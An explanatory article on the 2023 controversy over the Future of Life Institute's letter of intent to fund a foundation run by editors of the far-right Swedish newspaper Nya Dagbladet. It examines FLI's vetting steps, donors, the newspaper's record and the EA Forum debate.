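# The 2023 controversy over a Future of Life Institute grant offer to Nya Dagbladet

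## The institute, the newspaper and the magazine that reported the story

In August 2022 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, told the editors of Nya Dagbladet, a far-right Swedish online newspaper, that it intended to give $100,000 to a foundation they were setting up. The physicist Max Tegmark, then FLI's president, whose brother had written for the newspaper, signed a letter of intent. FLI says that it looked further into the foundation that autumn, rejected the proposal in November and never paid anything. On 13 January 2023 the Swedish anti-racist magazine Expo reported the letter, which the newspaper's side had given to a public authority. Five days later, in its *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023), FLI said that it had not known how extreme the newspaper was and that its first vetting had been insufficient.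 It promised to ask unfamiliar organisations for more information before taking their proposals further.

### The Future of Life Institute in 2022

Five people founded FLI in 2014: Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre; the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, then a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University. The same five made up its board in 2022. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023), the institute's mission is to steer powerful technology towards benefiting life and away from extreme, large-scale risks. In practice, it focused mainly on advanced AI and nuclear war. In 2022 it lobbied over the European Union's AI Act, and Tegmark testified on the act at a European Parliament hearing. FLI became more widely known in March 2023, two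 months after the Nya Dagbladet controversy, when it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

Tegmark was already well known in Sweden. Expo noted that he had been "Global Swede of the Year" in 2020 and that Swedish media often invited him to debate AI and nuclear weapons. He has since become FLI's chair, and Aguirre its president and chief executive, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Our people*.

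The first large donor was Elon Musk, whose name appeared in the headlines of both Expo's article and VICE World News's 19 January report. VICE put Musk's gifts at $10 million in 2015 and $4 million in 2021. Alexander (2022), in *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year*, found the 2021 gift in the Musk Foundation's tax filing. The $10 million was probably a commitment spread over several years. In *And the winners are…* (2015), Tegmark announced about $7 million for 37 research teams, payable over three years and funded by Musk and a second donor. FLI's contributions from all donors in 2015 came to only $2.1 million. Musk was also one of FLI's outside advisers, as was the actor Morgan Freeman. Tegmark told VICE that Musk had no part in grant decisions and that none of his money would have gone to Nya Dagbladet.

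Vitalik Buterin, the programmer behind the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave far more, and published figures for his 2021 gift differ by a factor of more than 25. VICE reported it as $25 million, but that was the size of a grants programme, which the *FLI June 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021) announced on 2 July 2021. In its own announcement, the Future of Life Institute thanked Buterin and the "Shiba Inu community", the holders of a cryptocurrency token, for making the programme possible, but did not say how much either had given.

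The tax filings point to a much larger gift. ProPublica, an American newsroom, republishes them on its page *Future Of Life Institute*, which shows FLI's contributions rising from under $0.5 million in 2020 to $670.5 million in 2021. The summary there does not list donors, but the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* describes Buterin as "our largest donor by far", and press reports have since put his gift at about $665 million in cryptocurrency. That is a value on paper, because a charity records donated assets at what they are worth when it receives them. FLI later reported a loss of $123.6 million on assets it sold in 2021, presumably mostly the donated cryptocurrency, and it ended the year with $537 million in assets.

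FLI first set aside $25 million for a programme. Buterin's gift was worth roughly $665 million when it arrived, and the amount FLI could spend was somewhere between those two figures. FLI raised only about $10,000 in 2022 and covered the rest of its spending from its endowment, so a grant paid that autumn would most likely have come from Buterin's gift. FLI says Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions. Neither Buterin nor Musk answered VICE's request for comment.

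FLI's rapid growth also bears on how well equipped it was to give money away. Its net assets had grown more than two-hundredfold in a year, from $2.4 million, and by its own account it had been "largely volunteer-run" until 2021. Salaries and executive pay rose from under $200,000 in 2021 to about $2.1 million in 2022. The annual report lists 19 staff, only one of them with "grants" in their job title. A funder that grew this fast may well have lacked established practices for vetting applicants it didn't know, but this is an inference, and FLI did not offer it as an excuse in its January statement.

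The proposed grant was small by FLI's standards. The five grants the annual report highlights for 2022 range from $170,000, for a programme at the University of Southern California, to $1.1 million, for a biodiversity project. The tax filing for that year lists total expenses of $379 million. FLI spent $4.4 million of that on its own activities, and most of the rest presumably went to other organisations.

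Expo counted three people on the FLI team that handled grant applications, including Tegmark, who signed the letter. That fits the notes to a podcast about the 2021 programme, in which the Future of Life Institute introduced Tegmark together with "our grants team, Andrea Berman and Daniel Filan". The 2022 annual report lists Berman as grants manager but does not mention Filan, so the third member at the time of the letter is uncertain.

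FLI involved people outside that group in some of its decisions. Experts reviewed almost 300 proposals for the 2015 round. *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) reported that an outside panel of 25 academics picked nine winners from almost 100 applicants for the 2022 AI safety fellowships. FLI has not described a similar review for the Nya Dagbladet Foundation. It refers to "our initial research and screening", and it promised outside review "in appropriate cases" only afterwards.

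In the 2021 announcement, FLI said that it could normally support only work associated with research institutions and other nonprofits, which may be why the money was to go to a foundation and not to the company that runs the newspaper. FLI also said that it did not accept unsolicited applications and would send instructions when a programme opened. In its January statement, it did not say which call, if any, the Swedish proposal had answered.

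### Why an institute concerned with AI and nuclear war pays for media

FLI had paid for media work for years, arguing that the risks it cares about depend partly on what voters and officials understand. Tegmark argued in the annual report that decision-makers are less likely to act recklessly if they know more about nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. With a war under way in Ukraine, FLI focused more on nuclear risk in 2022. It published an open letter against nuclear escalation and called for research proposals on the effects of a nuclear war.

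In its statement on the rejected proposal, FLI listed some of the projects it had funded. They included videos about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and nuclear war by Minutephysics, a YouTube channel that explains physics with quick drawings, and videos about ozone destruction and nuclear winter by its sister channel, MinuteEarth. FLI also listed *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film in which swarms of tiny armed drones choose and kill their own targets, and its sequel. The $170,000 for the University of Southern California similarly went to a programme that gives film and television writers accurate information. FLI was interested in what the programme could teach them about nuclear weapons and AI.

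These examples show that media grants were not unusual for FLI, but they are less helpful in judging this one. A video on nuclear winter has a fixed subject, and a funder can watch it. The Nya Dagbladet Foundation's registered aim, however, was to promote "independent journalism in Sweden", and its board consisted of the newspaper's senior editors, so a funder would have needed to know what kind of journalism they practised. FLI maintains that the proposal was for a media project directly related to its goals, and that it welcomes applications from media "across the political spectrum".

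In its 2021 announcement of the programme, however, FLI listed things that raise the risk of catastrophe by setting countries against one another, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics and "media-bias-fueled hyper-nationalism and jingoism". A newspaper like Nya Dagbladet was much closer to the problem FLI had described than to a remedy for it.

### Expo and Nya Dagbladet

Expo is both a magazine and the foundation that publishes it. Stieg Larsson, the journalist who later became famous for his crime novels, started it with others in 1995 and edited the magazine until his death in 2004. The Expo Foundation says it defends democracy and free speech against racist, far-right, antisemitic and totalitarian tendencies. It also calls itself politically unbiased, meaning that it has no ties to any party.

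Expo's standing in Sweden rests on its long specialisation in the far right. The NOA Project's *Expo*, a profile written in the organisation's own voice, describes Scandinavia's largest archive of far-right material, with tens of thousands of documents, and annual reports on the racist milieu since 2009. Expo also publishes a quarterly magazine and teaching materials for schools. Nordmark (2023), whose post brought the story to many of FLI's supporters, called it "an old and respected watchdog organization". FLI's January statement referred to it only as "a Swedish website", which would have told American readers little about the organisation questioning FLI.

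Expo calls Nya Dagbladet "pro-nazi". Readers can reasonably allow for Expo's stance when they weigh that description, which should be judged by what the newspaper printed. Expo obtained the letter through a public records request and gave VICE a copy. Readers don't have to rely on Expo to know that the letter exists, because FLI has confirmed that it wrote such a letter.

Markus Andersson, once a leading figure in the far-right National Democrats party, founded the online newspaper Nya Dagbladet ("New Daily") in 2012 and still edited it at the time of the affair. The paper advocated ethnopluralism, the doctrine that ethnic groups should live in separate territories, and published Holocaust revisionism and conspiracy theories.

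### Effective altruism and why its members took notice

Effective altruists asked many of the sharpest questions in English. Members of this movement try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, and they compare causes and charities to decide which to support. Fortune (2022) traced the approach to utilitarianism, the view that one should seek the greatest benefit for the greatest number. Many members conclude that preventing a catastrophe that could end humanity is among the best uses of a donation, because so many lives depend on it. Alexander accordingly counted the risks of AI and biotechnology, two of FLI's subjects, among the movement's top priorities.

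FLI therefore shared causes and some donors with the movement. The topic page *Future of Life Institute* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, lists $1.9 million in funding from Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to effective altruism, and $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2021, FLI introduced Buterin as a "philanthropic supporter of effective altruism".

Still, FLI's tie to effective altruism was loose. Its annual report for 2022 does not use the words "effective altruism". Open Philanthropy's support included general grants of between $100,000 and $250,000 a year from 2017 to 2020, which were useful sums for a small nonprofit but trivial compared with what Buterin gave. Open Philanthropy also seems to have seen FLI as an independent organisation it liked rather than a branch of its own. When it explained one of the $100,000 grants, it said that FLI's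 past work had impressed it and that it had "some reservations" about the current plans.

The story's timing made the effective altruism community more sensitive to it than it might otherwise have been. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had gone bankrupt in November 2022, the month in which FLI says it turned the Swedish foundation down. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promoted effective altruism heavily and promised to give away a fortune once estimated at more than $22 billion. Groups that had counted on his money had to look for other funding, and people in the movement argued about how closely it had looked at the people it dealt with. Two months later, the story about FLI raised doubts about where another organisation backed by a cryptocurrency fortune had nearly sent its money.

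The argument took place largely on the EA Forum, where members post and discuss essays and news. Nordmark's post linked to Expo's article, and on 16 January he added FLI's first official statement, two days before FLI published a fuller version on its website. Not everyone there thought the movement was much to blame. One commenter under Nordmark's post argued that the case was "significantly different" from a similar failure at Open Philanthropy or at the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's central organisation.

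## What Nya Dagbladet published, and what a check in 2022 would have found

How badly FLI's initial vetting failed depends on what Nya Dagbladet had published by the summer of 2022 and how easily someone unfamiliar with the newspaper could have found it. FLI told the foundation in August that it intended to pay the grant, and Tegmark's letter of intent is dated 7 September. Later articles help readers judge the newspaper, but FLI could not have known about them when it declared its intention.

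### The newspaper's politics

Andersson's nationalist politics predated the newspaper. In 2008, according to Expo (2025), he was the driving force behind a campaign called Aktion för Sverige ("Action for Sweden"). The campaign, his now-defunct former party the National Democrats, and Nya Dagbladet all called themselves ethnopluralist.

The word could mislead someone who didn't know it, because "pluralism" usually suggests different people living together rather than apart. Nya Dagbladet also ran a campaign for "ethnic rights". One of the campaign's stated purposes was "a healthy population development", in Expo's translation. Some articles promoted the "population replacement" conspiracy theory, in which elites deliberately replace native Europeans with immigrants, and others warned that Muslims were trying to conquer Europe.

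During the pandemic the newspaper championed the Swedish protests against covid-19 restrictions. In *The Murky Overlaps Between Swedish COVID Protests And The Radical Right*, an English-language article about the demonstrations of spring 2021, Önnerfors described the newspaper as a radical-right outlet that hailed the protest group Freedom Sweden as a liberation movement. On 24 March 2021 it printed an opinion piece by the group's leader, Filip Sjöström, attacking Sweden's covid policy. Expo later concluded that the newspaper had played an essential part in organising the protests.

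Expo also found that the newspaper had leaned towards Russia for several years. In September 2022 Nya Dagbladet published an article about a fake report attributed to an American think tank, and the Russian embassy in Sweden shared the article.

After a state authority rejected its application for press support in 2020, *Nya Dagbladet* published the names and pictures of individual officials. The daily *Dagens Nyheter* reported at the time that the authority's employees felt threatened.

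### The Holocaust editorial and the call to vote for a Nazi group

Andersson's own most damaging article was an editorial published on 27 January 2020, International Holocaust Remembrance Day. He complained that hardly anyone dared to point out the flaws in "the official story" of the Holocaust, and he accused Jews of falsely alleging mass murder. He claimed that the figure of six million dead had a religious significance and had circulated long before the Second World War "without any basis in reality". In the passages that Expo translated, he treats the scale of the murder as a Jewish invention but does not deny that Germany murdered Jews.

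Per Nordin, then one of the newspaper's editors, argued in an article before the Swedish general election of 11 September 2022 that nationalists should vote for the Nordic Resistance Movement rather than its rival Alternative for Sweden, an ethnonationalist party. He objected that Alternative for Sweden did not intend to "abolish the influence of the Jewish lobby". He praised the Nordic Resistance Movement for being consistent and serious about what he called "the struggle against Jewish racism". In the same article, Expo reported, he described Jewish interest groups as the strongest force turning Western societies into multicultural ones.

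The Nordic Resistance Movement is a neo-Nazi organisation that dates from 1997. *Sweden*, Finnsiö's chapter in a book from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, described it as cult-like and strictly hierarchical, with openly revolutionary goals and a habit of glorifying violence. Three active members went to prison for their part in bomb attacks on leftists and asylum seekers in Gothenburg in 2016 and 2017. An appeal court found too little evidence to convict anyone of the one bombing that maimed a man, and the prosecutor did not allege that the movement's leaders had ordered the attacks.

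Anyone following Swedish extremism in 2022 would have known that the movement was not an ordinary party. In March that year the Anti-Defamation League (ADL, 2022), an American organisation, called it the region's most dangerous right-wing extremist group in a report written with the Expo Foundation. The report recorded 185 "combat training" sessions in 2020 alone. The United States had not yet classified the movement as a terrorist group when Nordin recommended it, and did so only in the summer of 2024, according to The Local (2025), an English-language news site in Sweden.

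### Whether "pro-Nazi" was a fair label

Expo called the newspaper "pro-nazi" mainly because of Andersson's editorial and Nordin's article. It wrote that the newspaper's rhetoric had become "increasingly and overtly antisemitic and pro-nazi" in recent years. The Future of Life Institute disputed the label in its first statement, posted on the EA Forum, pointing out that the newspaper had received press support in 2021, under a centre-left government. The state awards such support under general rules, so the payment is weak evidence about what the newspaper printed.

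Forum members looked at Nya Dagbladet for themselves, roughly as a grant reviewer might have done the previous summer. Unlike such a reviewer, they already knew from Expo what to expect, yet several still had doubts afterward.

One reader went through the headlines and introductions of the top stories, which included the newspaper's frozen bank account, a former Barclays chief executive's links to Jeffrey Epstein, shoplifting, and calls to a child abuse helpline. This reader thought the site resembled a somewhat milder version of Breitbart News, the American right-wing outlet. Another found it only a bit more sensational and extreme than the *New York Post* and suggested that "pro-nazi" might be an exaggeration. A third scanned the front page on two days and reported plenty of covid conspiracy theories and some pro-Russian and anti-immigration material, but nothing that suggested Holocaust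 denial or replacement theory. The third reader had not opened any opinion pieces and said the site might still contain such material.

A forum member who looked at the opinion pieces found several claiming that the 2020 US presidential election had been stolen, one titled "The image of slavery needs nuance", and an editorial arguing that civilians were not the targets of Russian shelling. The same reader thought the individual news stories seemed sane enough, but that the selection stuck closely to subjects popular with conspiracy theorists.

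Someone else then linked to the newspaper's collected articles on the Holocaust and to Andersson's editorial, which the commenter called "very classic Holocaust denialism". The commenter argued that Nazi sympathisers are usually at least somewhat subtle, though this one had not been particularly subtle. Another member pointed out that a newspaper about to lose its bank account might not have a typical front page.

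The discussion moved some people in the other direction. One commenter, who had called the newspaper "openly" far-right, withdrew the word "openly" after deciding that the paper was openly populist but that its far-right leanings were not immediately obvious. The same commenter noted that "pro-nazi" might be false on some definitions, since the newspaper did not seem to call openly for the persecution of Jews. The commenter cared less about the exact label than about why FLI had considered a grant to such a newspaper at all.

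"Pro-Nazi" is a defensible description of how Nya Dagbladet's leading figures used it. One editor used the newspaper to recommend a Nazi organisation to voters, and the editor-in-chief used it to dispute the Holocaust. The label would mislead readers who took it to mean that the newspaper called itself Nazi or that its everyday news looked like Nazi propaganda. Some forum members confused the question by arguing about whether the newspaper was "neo-Nazi", a stronger claim than Expo's. Expo's 2025 report was more specific, calling the newspaper far-right and adding that it "has even publicly supported nazis". The newspaper's declared ethnopluralism is enough to justify "far-right", even without Nordin's article.

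### What a search could have found before the letter

A former due-diligence researcher tried to reconstruct the search in the discussion of the Future of Life Institute's fuller statement on the EA Forum. The researcher said that checks for corporate clients often start with Google, though they involve much more. A search for "Nya Dagbladet" brought up the newspaper's Swedish Wikipedia article. The researcher skimmed the version from around autumn 2022 through Google Translate and found the link to the National Democrats, the label "ethnopluralist", and at least one columnist known for antisemitic conspiracy theories.

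The researcher called FLI's failure to act on these signs "stunning", but accepted that Wikipedia should be read with some skepticism and that some of the signs did not immediately check out. The signs were reasons to read further, but would not have justified a rejection by themselves.

By January 2023 the Swedish article had a harsher introduction, which described the newspaper as nationalist and sceptical of science, and as often citing pseudoscience and opposition to vaccines. One forum member quoted it to show how easy the check would have been. Another pointed out that editors had added the material on pseudoscience, vaccine scepticism and the Nordic Resistance Movement on 14 September 2022, a week after the date on Tegmark's letter. Neither this commenter nor the former researcher listed the party link or the ethnopluralist label among the late additions, so the article very probably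 included the link and the label in August.

A reviewer in 2022 would have found no English Wikipedia article about Nya Dagbladet. The article dates from 15 January 2023, two days after Expo published its investigation, and a forum member guessed that the investigation or the discussion of it had prompted the page. Critics who quoted the article as proof of FLI's carelessness were using a source that did not exist when FLI made its decision.

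There was English material elsewhere. An article by Önnerfors described the newspaper as known for its "declared ecofascist, ethnopluralist and anti-globalist positions". It was almost certainly online more than a year before the letter, because it discussed the spring 2021 protests as recent events. A reviewer would have had to look past the first search result to find it, because it is a long piece about the protests that mentions the newspaper only as a passing example. Expo's own coverage was in Swedish. It had written about the mobilisation for the protests in March 2021 and named Andersson as Nya Dagbladet's editor.

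The newspaper's description of itself is the most useful evidence, because it does not depend on a critic's opinion. Lingua Sinica's *Nya Dagbladet*, an undated profile, says the newspaper "describes itself as humanist and ethnopluralist". That may not be independent confirmation, since the wording closely follows the Swedish Wikipedia article. FLI's own account is better evidence. It says that during due diligence that autumn, FLI "found the term 'ethnopluralism' endorsed in Nya Dagbladet" and treated this as a reason to reject the proposal. Together with Önnerfors's description from the year before, this makes it very likely that a reader could have found the same thing in August.

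Nya Dagbladet's ethnopluralist statement may no longer be on its website. Expo reported in 2025 that the newspaper had deleted the statement after several media outlets, including Expo, wrote about it, but gave no date for the deletion. The current website is therefore a poor guide to what FLI could have read in 2022, and it probably makes FLI's mistake look more understandable than it was.

It is harder to tell when Nordin's article appeared. Expo placed it in the run-up to the election, which was four days after the date on the letter. It may have appeared while FLI was still considering the proposal, between the August decision and the letter, or in the last days of the campaign, so we can't assume that FLI overlooked it.

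| Material | When it appeared | Available before 7 September 2022? |
|---|---|---|
| Andersson's editorial on the Holocaust | 27 January 2020 | Yes, in Swedish |
| *Dagens Nyheter* on the officials who felt menaced | 2020 | Yes, in Swedish |
| Önnerfors on the covid protests | Probably 2021 | Almost certainly, in English |
| The newspaper's ethnopluralist self-description | By 2021 | Very probably, in Swedish |
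| Party link and ethnopluralist label on the Swedish Wikipedia | Before 14 September 2022 | Very probably |
| Nordin's call to vote for the Nordic Resistance Movement | Before 11 September 2022 | Uncertain |
| The article about the fake think-tank report | September 2022 | Too late for the August decision |
| Swedish Wikipedia on the Nordic Resistance Movement, vaccines and pseudoscience | 14 September 2022 | No |
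| English Wikipedia article | 15 January 2023 | No |

One forum member estimated that half an hour of googling would have uncovered at least some of the newspaper's character. People who already know the answer tend to underestimate how long it takes to find, but the estimate seems reasonable for the party link and the word "ethnopluralist". Half an hour is also a short time to spend checking the recipient of a $100,000 grant. Andersson's editorial would have been hard to find without looking through the archive.

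### FLI's reasons for missing it

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) said it knew from its initial research that the foundation shared its leadership with Nya Dagbladet, a small online newspaper that FLI "classified politically as right-of-center with an establishment-critical slant". FLI had also noticed that the newspaper seemed to be one of the few in Sweden to speak out against stationing nuclear weapons there. FLI has not named the person who did the screening or described what they read.

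FLI explained its mistake partly by saying that the newspaper "downplays such extremism" and that its character and history were therefore not evident from its website or the proposal. FLI did not publish the proposal, so outsiders cannot check what Andersson and his colleagues disclosed in it. The foundation's stated purpose of promoting "independent journalism" gave no sign of extremism.

The forum members who looked at the website and took the newspaper for a populist tabloid are good evidence in FLI's favour, because some of them missed the worst material even though they had a specific accusation to test. Mathilda Åkerlund, a media researcher at the University of Gothenburg, told Expo in 2025 that platforms spreading far-right narratives often run neutral news alongside more slanted pieces. A reviewer who opened only the front page might well have judged the newspaper to be something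 like "right-of-center".

But a check that went beyond the website's front page could have found that the newspaper had publicly endorsed ethnopluralism and that Andersson had published his view of the Holocaust in a signed editorial. Language is a weak excuse too. One forum member noted that machine translation between Swedish and English usually works well, and Tegmark, who signed the letter, grew up in Sweden. His brother also wrote for the newspaper. FLI's explanation therefore holds for a quick look at the website, but a foundation whose board consisted of the newspaper's senior editors needed a closer check.

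FLI also blamed public debate, arguing that people now use highly charged labels so casually that many such accusations "are open to question upon examination". Through its due diligence, FLI had since confirmed that the labels can "sometimes" be accurate. At least one forum member sympathised, writing that they were just as suspicious of any story with "Far-Right" in the headline.

This argument has some merit. Political insults are easy to make, and a funder that dropped every applicant whom somebody had called an extremist would let applicants' enemies block their grants. The dispute over "pro-nazi" is an example, because sensible people doubted the word until someone showed them the editorial.

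However, blaming loose accusations of extremism for what happened in August is difficult to reconcile with FLI's claim that it was "simply not aware" of the newspaper's extreme nature. Such accusations could have misled FLI only if it had seen and discounted some, in which case it had a warning and did not follow it up far enough. FLI's statement does not make clear whether it had seen any. This matters because a reviewer who never searched needs a better checklist, while one who searched and dismissed the results needs better judgement.

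The argument about labels also does not apply to the clearest evidence. Andersson's role in the National Democrats was a matter of fact, and the newspaper called itself "ethnopluralist". When FLI came across that word in the autumn, it called the doctrine "blatantly inconsistent" with its core values, a conclusion it could reach without trusting labels from Expo or anyone else.

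## How the proposal was approved, put in a letter and rejected

Before FLI came across the word "ethnopluralism" in Nya Dagbladet, it had told the newspaper's editors that it intended to fund their foundation, and Tegmark had put this in writing. FLI maintains that it could still withdraw, because it had more checks to make and a contract to sign before it paid anything.

### The seven steps

In its January statement, the Future of Life Institute listed seven steps between receiving a proposal and paying a grant. It wrote that the Swedish proposal "made it through" step 4 in August 2022 and that the institute rejected it during step 5 in November.

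| Step | What FLI does | The Nya Dagbladet Foundation's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receives the proposal | FLI gives no date |
| 2 | Evaluates and vets it | FLI took the newspaper for "right-of-center" |
| 3 | Decides that it intends to make a grant | By August 2022 |
| 4 | Tells the applicant | August; Tegmark's letter has the date 7 September |
| 5 | Carries out further due diligence on the applicant | FLI rejected the proposal in November |
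| 6 | Sends a legally binding grant agreement | Not reached |
| 7 | Pays the grant | Not reached |

FLI can't have had much to examine at step 2, because the Nya Dagbladet Foundation had no accounts or past projects yet. Expo reported that the foundation held its founding meeting in the town of Avesta on 1 August. If it applied after that, FLI received the proposal, vetted it, made its decision and announced it within a month. If the editors applied earlier, they did so for a foundation that did not yet exist.

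FLI has not explained what it does at step 5 that it doesn't do at step 2. A staff member at the Centre for Effective Altruism, writing on the EA Forum in a personal capacity, guessed that due diligence usually deals with formalities, such as checking the applicant's identity and whether the funder can legally pay them. The commenter expected a funder to have decided by then whether the grant was a good idea. A funder that regularly announced a sum and then withdrew it would disappoint applicants and create problems for itself. The commenter would have worried less about this case if FLI often rejected proposals at step 5. Another forum member had already asked Tegmark how often that happened, but FLI gave no figure in its January statement.

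VICE World News and FLI also disagreed about how to describe these steps. VICE wrote that FLI had "offered" the grant in August and had "immediately revoked" the grant agreement when it learned of the newspaper's politics. FLI objected the same day in a note added to its statement, saying that by "offering a grant" it means sending a grant agreement, which it never did. VICE was wrong about the agreement, since there was none to revoke. But most people would call it an offer when a funder tells an applicant that it intends to give them $100,000.

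### What the money was for

FLI has described the project only as "a media project". In his first forum statement, Tegmark called it "directly related to FLI's goals". A few days later, in a fuller statement on its website, FLI called it a project "considered directly related" to those goals, which leaves open whether FLI still thought so.

Andersson described the money differently to the County Administrative Board. In Expo's translation, he wrote that the donor meant it to promote independent journalism in Sweden through the foundation. He did not mention AI or nuclear war. He may have been repeating the foundation's formal purpose, because the official had asked whether the foundation could afford to pursue it. But if his description was accurate, the grant was closer to general support for the newspaper's editors than to a project on the risks that concern FLI.

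FLI has named only one link between its mission and the newspaper, which is the newspaper's opposition to stationing nuclear weapons in Sweden. This was a topical question that summer because Sweden had applied to join NATO in May 2022. But FLI did not say that the project was about nuclear weapons. The newspaper's position is also less reassuring than FLI may have thought, because a pro-Russian newspaper has reasons to oppose Western nuclear weapons in Sweden that have little to do with preventing nuclear war.

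Forum members asked several times what the project was and why FLI had picked this newspaper over others. One asked whether the money was for more articles in favour of nuclear de-escalation. FLI did not answer these questions in either of its statements. It disclosed one budget detail, that the proposal asked for no money for Tegmark's brother.

In the absence of an answer, one commenter under Nordmark's post guessed that the grant was a hurried attempt to keep the newspaper running after its bank account was frozen. Another replied that FLI had become involved several months before the reported freeze, although the newspaper's quarrel with its bank may have started earlier. The first commenter later withdrew the comment, and there is no other evidence for the guess.

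### The letter of 7 September

Tegmark addressed his letter to Andersson. Its date, September 7, comes from a commenter under Nordmark's post, who quoted from the letter "published by Expo".

The letter is three sentences long. In the first, Tegmark confirmed that FLI "has approved a grant" of $100,000 to the foundation, which was "currently under registration". In the second, he explained that US law allowed FLI to give money only to nonprofit organisations and stated FLI's "intent to transfer the grant amount promptly" once the foundation was registered. He ended by inviting questions.

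Registration is the only condition in the letter. Tegmark did not mention further due diligence or a grant agreement, although both were still to come according to FLI's list of steps. He also did not describe the project or ask the foundation to report how it spent the money.

FLI says that it often announces its intention in an informal email and that it wrote a letter in this case because the foundation asked for one. FLI places step 4 in August, though the letter dates from September, probably because someone told the foundation informally in August and the formal letter followed. But in that case the proposal was already at step 5 when Tegmark signed, and he left out a check that FLI should have been carrying out at the time. Alternatively, the letter itself was step 4 and FLI's chronology is wrong by at least a week, which would not change much else.

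### The registration in Dalarna

Under Swedish law a foundation is, roughly, money or other property set aside to serve a particular purpose over a long period, so an official who registers one has reason to ask whether it has enough. The Nya Dagbladet Foundation had about $9,500, a gift from Aeon Media AB, the company through which Andersson ran the newspaper's website. Expo reported that the official at the County Administrative Board doubted that this was enough to make the foundation viable, and also raised a few minor technical points.

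In early September Andersson answered that there was a "big donor", an American foundation that had "approved an application" for $100,000, more than ten times what the recipient foundation had. The newspaper sent the board Tegmark's letter in support. The dates suggest that Andersson wanted a formal letter because of the official's doubts, though neither he nor FLI has confirmed this.

The board replied that it could not consider money that the donor had not yet granted, and told the newspaper to revise the foundation's formal purpose instead. The board registered the foundation on 20 October. Expo did not report how the official's doubts about the capital were settled, but presumably a revised purpose made the small sum acceptable.

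In January, one forum member supposed that FLI's promise had been "secure enough" for the board to register the foundation. Expo's account contradicts this. The board formally disregarded the grant, and although the official may have been privately reassured to learn that a rich American institute backed the applicants, there is no evidence of it. Sending in the letter made it a public record, which is how Expo came to read it.

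One commenter under Nordmark's post wondered whether FLI had ever planned to pay, or had only pretended to so that the board would register the foundation. The letter would have been an odd way to achieve that, since it was addressed to Andersson and contained no request to the board. FLI has also consistently said that it did intend to make the grant, which is more embarrassing to admit than having pretended.

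Tegmark later cited the registration in his first forum statement, arguing that Sweden's former centre-left government had "certified the Foundation as charitable" and so evidently did not share Expo's view that it was pro-Nazi. But a county board registered the foundation, two days after that government left office. The board looked at the foundation's money and formal purpose, so the registration is no evidence about the editors' politics.

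### A statement of intention or a promise

The Future of Life Institute says that the letter "was not binding or intended to be binding". It argues that anyone who has received one of its grants knows the process ends with a contract of several pages, and that funders often write such letters when applicants ask for them.

FLI's critics on the EA Forum took the letter at face value. Tegmark had written that FLI had approved the grant and was waiting only for the foundation to be registered. One critic argued that FLI would therefore have sent the money if the foundation had already been registered. The same critic concluded that FLI had been untruthful in either the letter or its January statement, because it could not have already approved the grant if it still had another round of vetting to do.

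Another forum member suggested that FLI had vetted the newspaper badly, sincerely decided to fund the foundation, and written the letter because the foundation asked for it. In this account, FLI then looked more closely and changed its mind. The member argued that most proposals presumably pass due diligence, so FLI could honestly announce an intention before it had finished checking, and would have been lying only if it had expected to find something wrong.

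That is a good answer to the charge that FLI lied about its intention, but it does not explain the words "has approved a grant". In its January statement, FLI described signing the contract as "the final step in approving a grant". By that definition, FLI had not approved this grant in September, and Tegmark's letter was inaccurate. The simplest explanation is that Tegmark expected the grant to be approved and carelessly wrote as if it already had been.

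Forum members also disagreed about what such letters normally mean. One thought the wording resembled a letter to their local effective altruism group, in which the funder said, in effect, that it had approved the grant and now wanted the group to fill in some due diligence forms. This member thought the foundation very probably knew that more checks were coming. A commenter who had run nonprofits for some time said the money had followed every time they had received a letter like FLI's. In their experience, foundations were careful not to send such a clear message until they had made a final decision, since $100,000 is a year or two of somebody's salary. A third compared the letter with a job offer they had once received before a background check, in which the employer had stated plainly that the offer depended on the result.

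These are anecdotes that people had little means of verifying, and one critic asked to see the local group's letter. Still, they conflict less than they seem to. Even the local group, which FLI's defender offered as a parallel, learned from its funder that it still had forms to fill in. Tegmark's letter to Andersson contained no such warning. Andersson may have received one by email or phone, but neither side has said so. He told the county board that the donor had "approved" the application, though he had an obvious reason to make the money sound certain.

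Events after 20 October are a better test of the two readings. From that day the foundation met the only condition in the letter, but FLI did not pay. If FLI had been waiting only for registration, the money should have arrived within days or a few weeks. The delay fits FLI's claim that it still had to send a contract, but it would also fit a slow office or an applicant who was late in sending proof of registration. The delay also doesn't show what FLI would have done if the foundation had been registered in August. FLI might have rushed through step 5 and paid before anyone noticed the word "ethnopluralism".

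One of the most careful critics under Nordmark's post objected that FLI had called the grant approved without settling whether the foundation was a fit recipient, not that the letter left out legal and technical preconditions. In the commenter's view, FLI must have approved the grant without looking at what the applicants published, approved it despite knowing about their extremism, or made a misleading statement that others might rely on. FLI later conceded that its vetting was insufficient, which amounts to admitting much of the first possibility. The letter was also misleading, whatever Tegmark intended. There is no good evidence that FLI knew how extreme the newspaper was.

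FLI would probably have had the better case in court. American courts don't usually enforce a promise to make a gift. They may do so if the recipient gave something in return, or if the recipient reasonably acted on the promise and it would be unjust to let the donor back out. Some states also enforce pledges to charities more readily than others. Tegmark had declared only an "intent", which is weaker than a promise. The editors had founded their foundation and applied to register it before they had his letter, so they would have struggled to show that they did so because of it. But this doesn't settle what troubled the critics, because even an unenforceable letter can give a false impression to an official who reads it.

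### What US law allowed

Tegmark's explanation for making the foundation register was also inaccurate, at least as a description of US tax law. Under a 1968 Internal Revenue Service (IRS) ruling, *Rev. Rul. 68-489*, a charity can keep its tax exemption while funding an organisation that is not a charity. The charity must limit the money to specific projects that further its own charitable purposes, keep control over how the recipient uses the money, and keep records showing that the recipient spent it properly.

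The IRS (2019) confirmed in a letter to a member of Congress that the old ruling still reflected its official position on public charities that make grants abroad. FLI appears to be a public charity, because ProPublica lists its tax returns as Form 990. Private foundations, which typically get their money from one donor and mostly make grants, file Form 990-PF.

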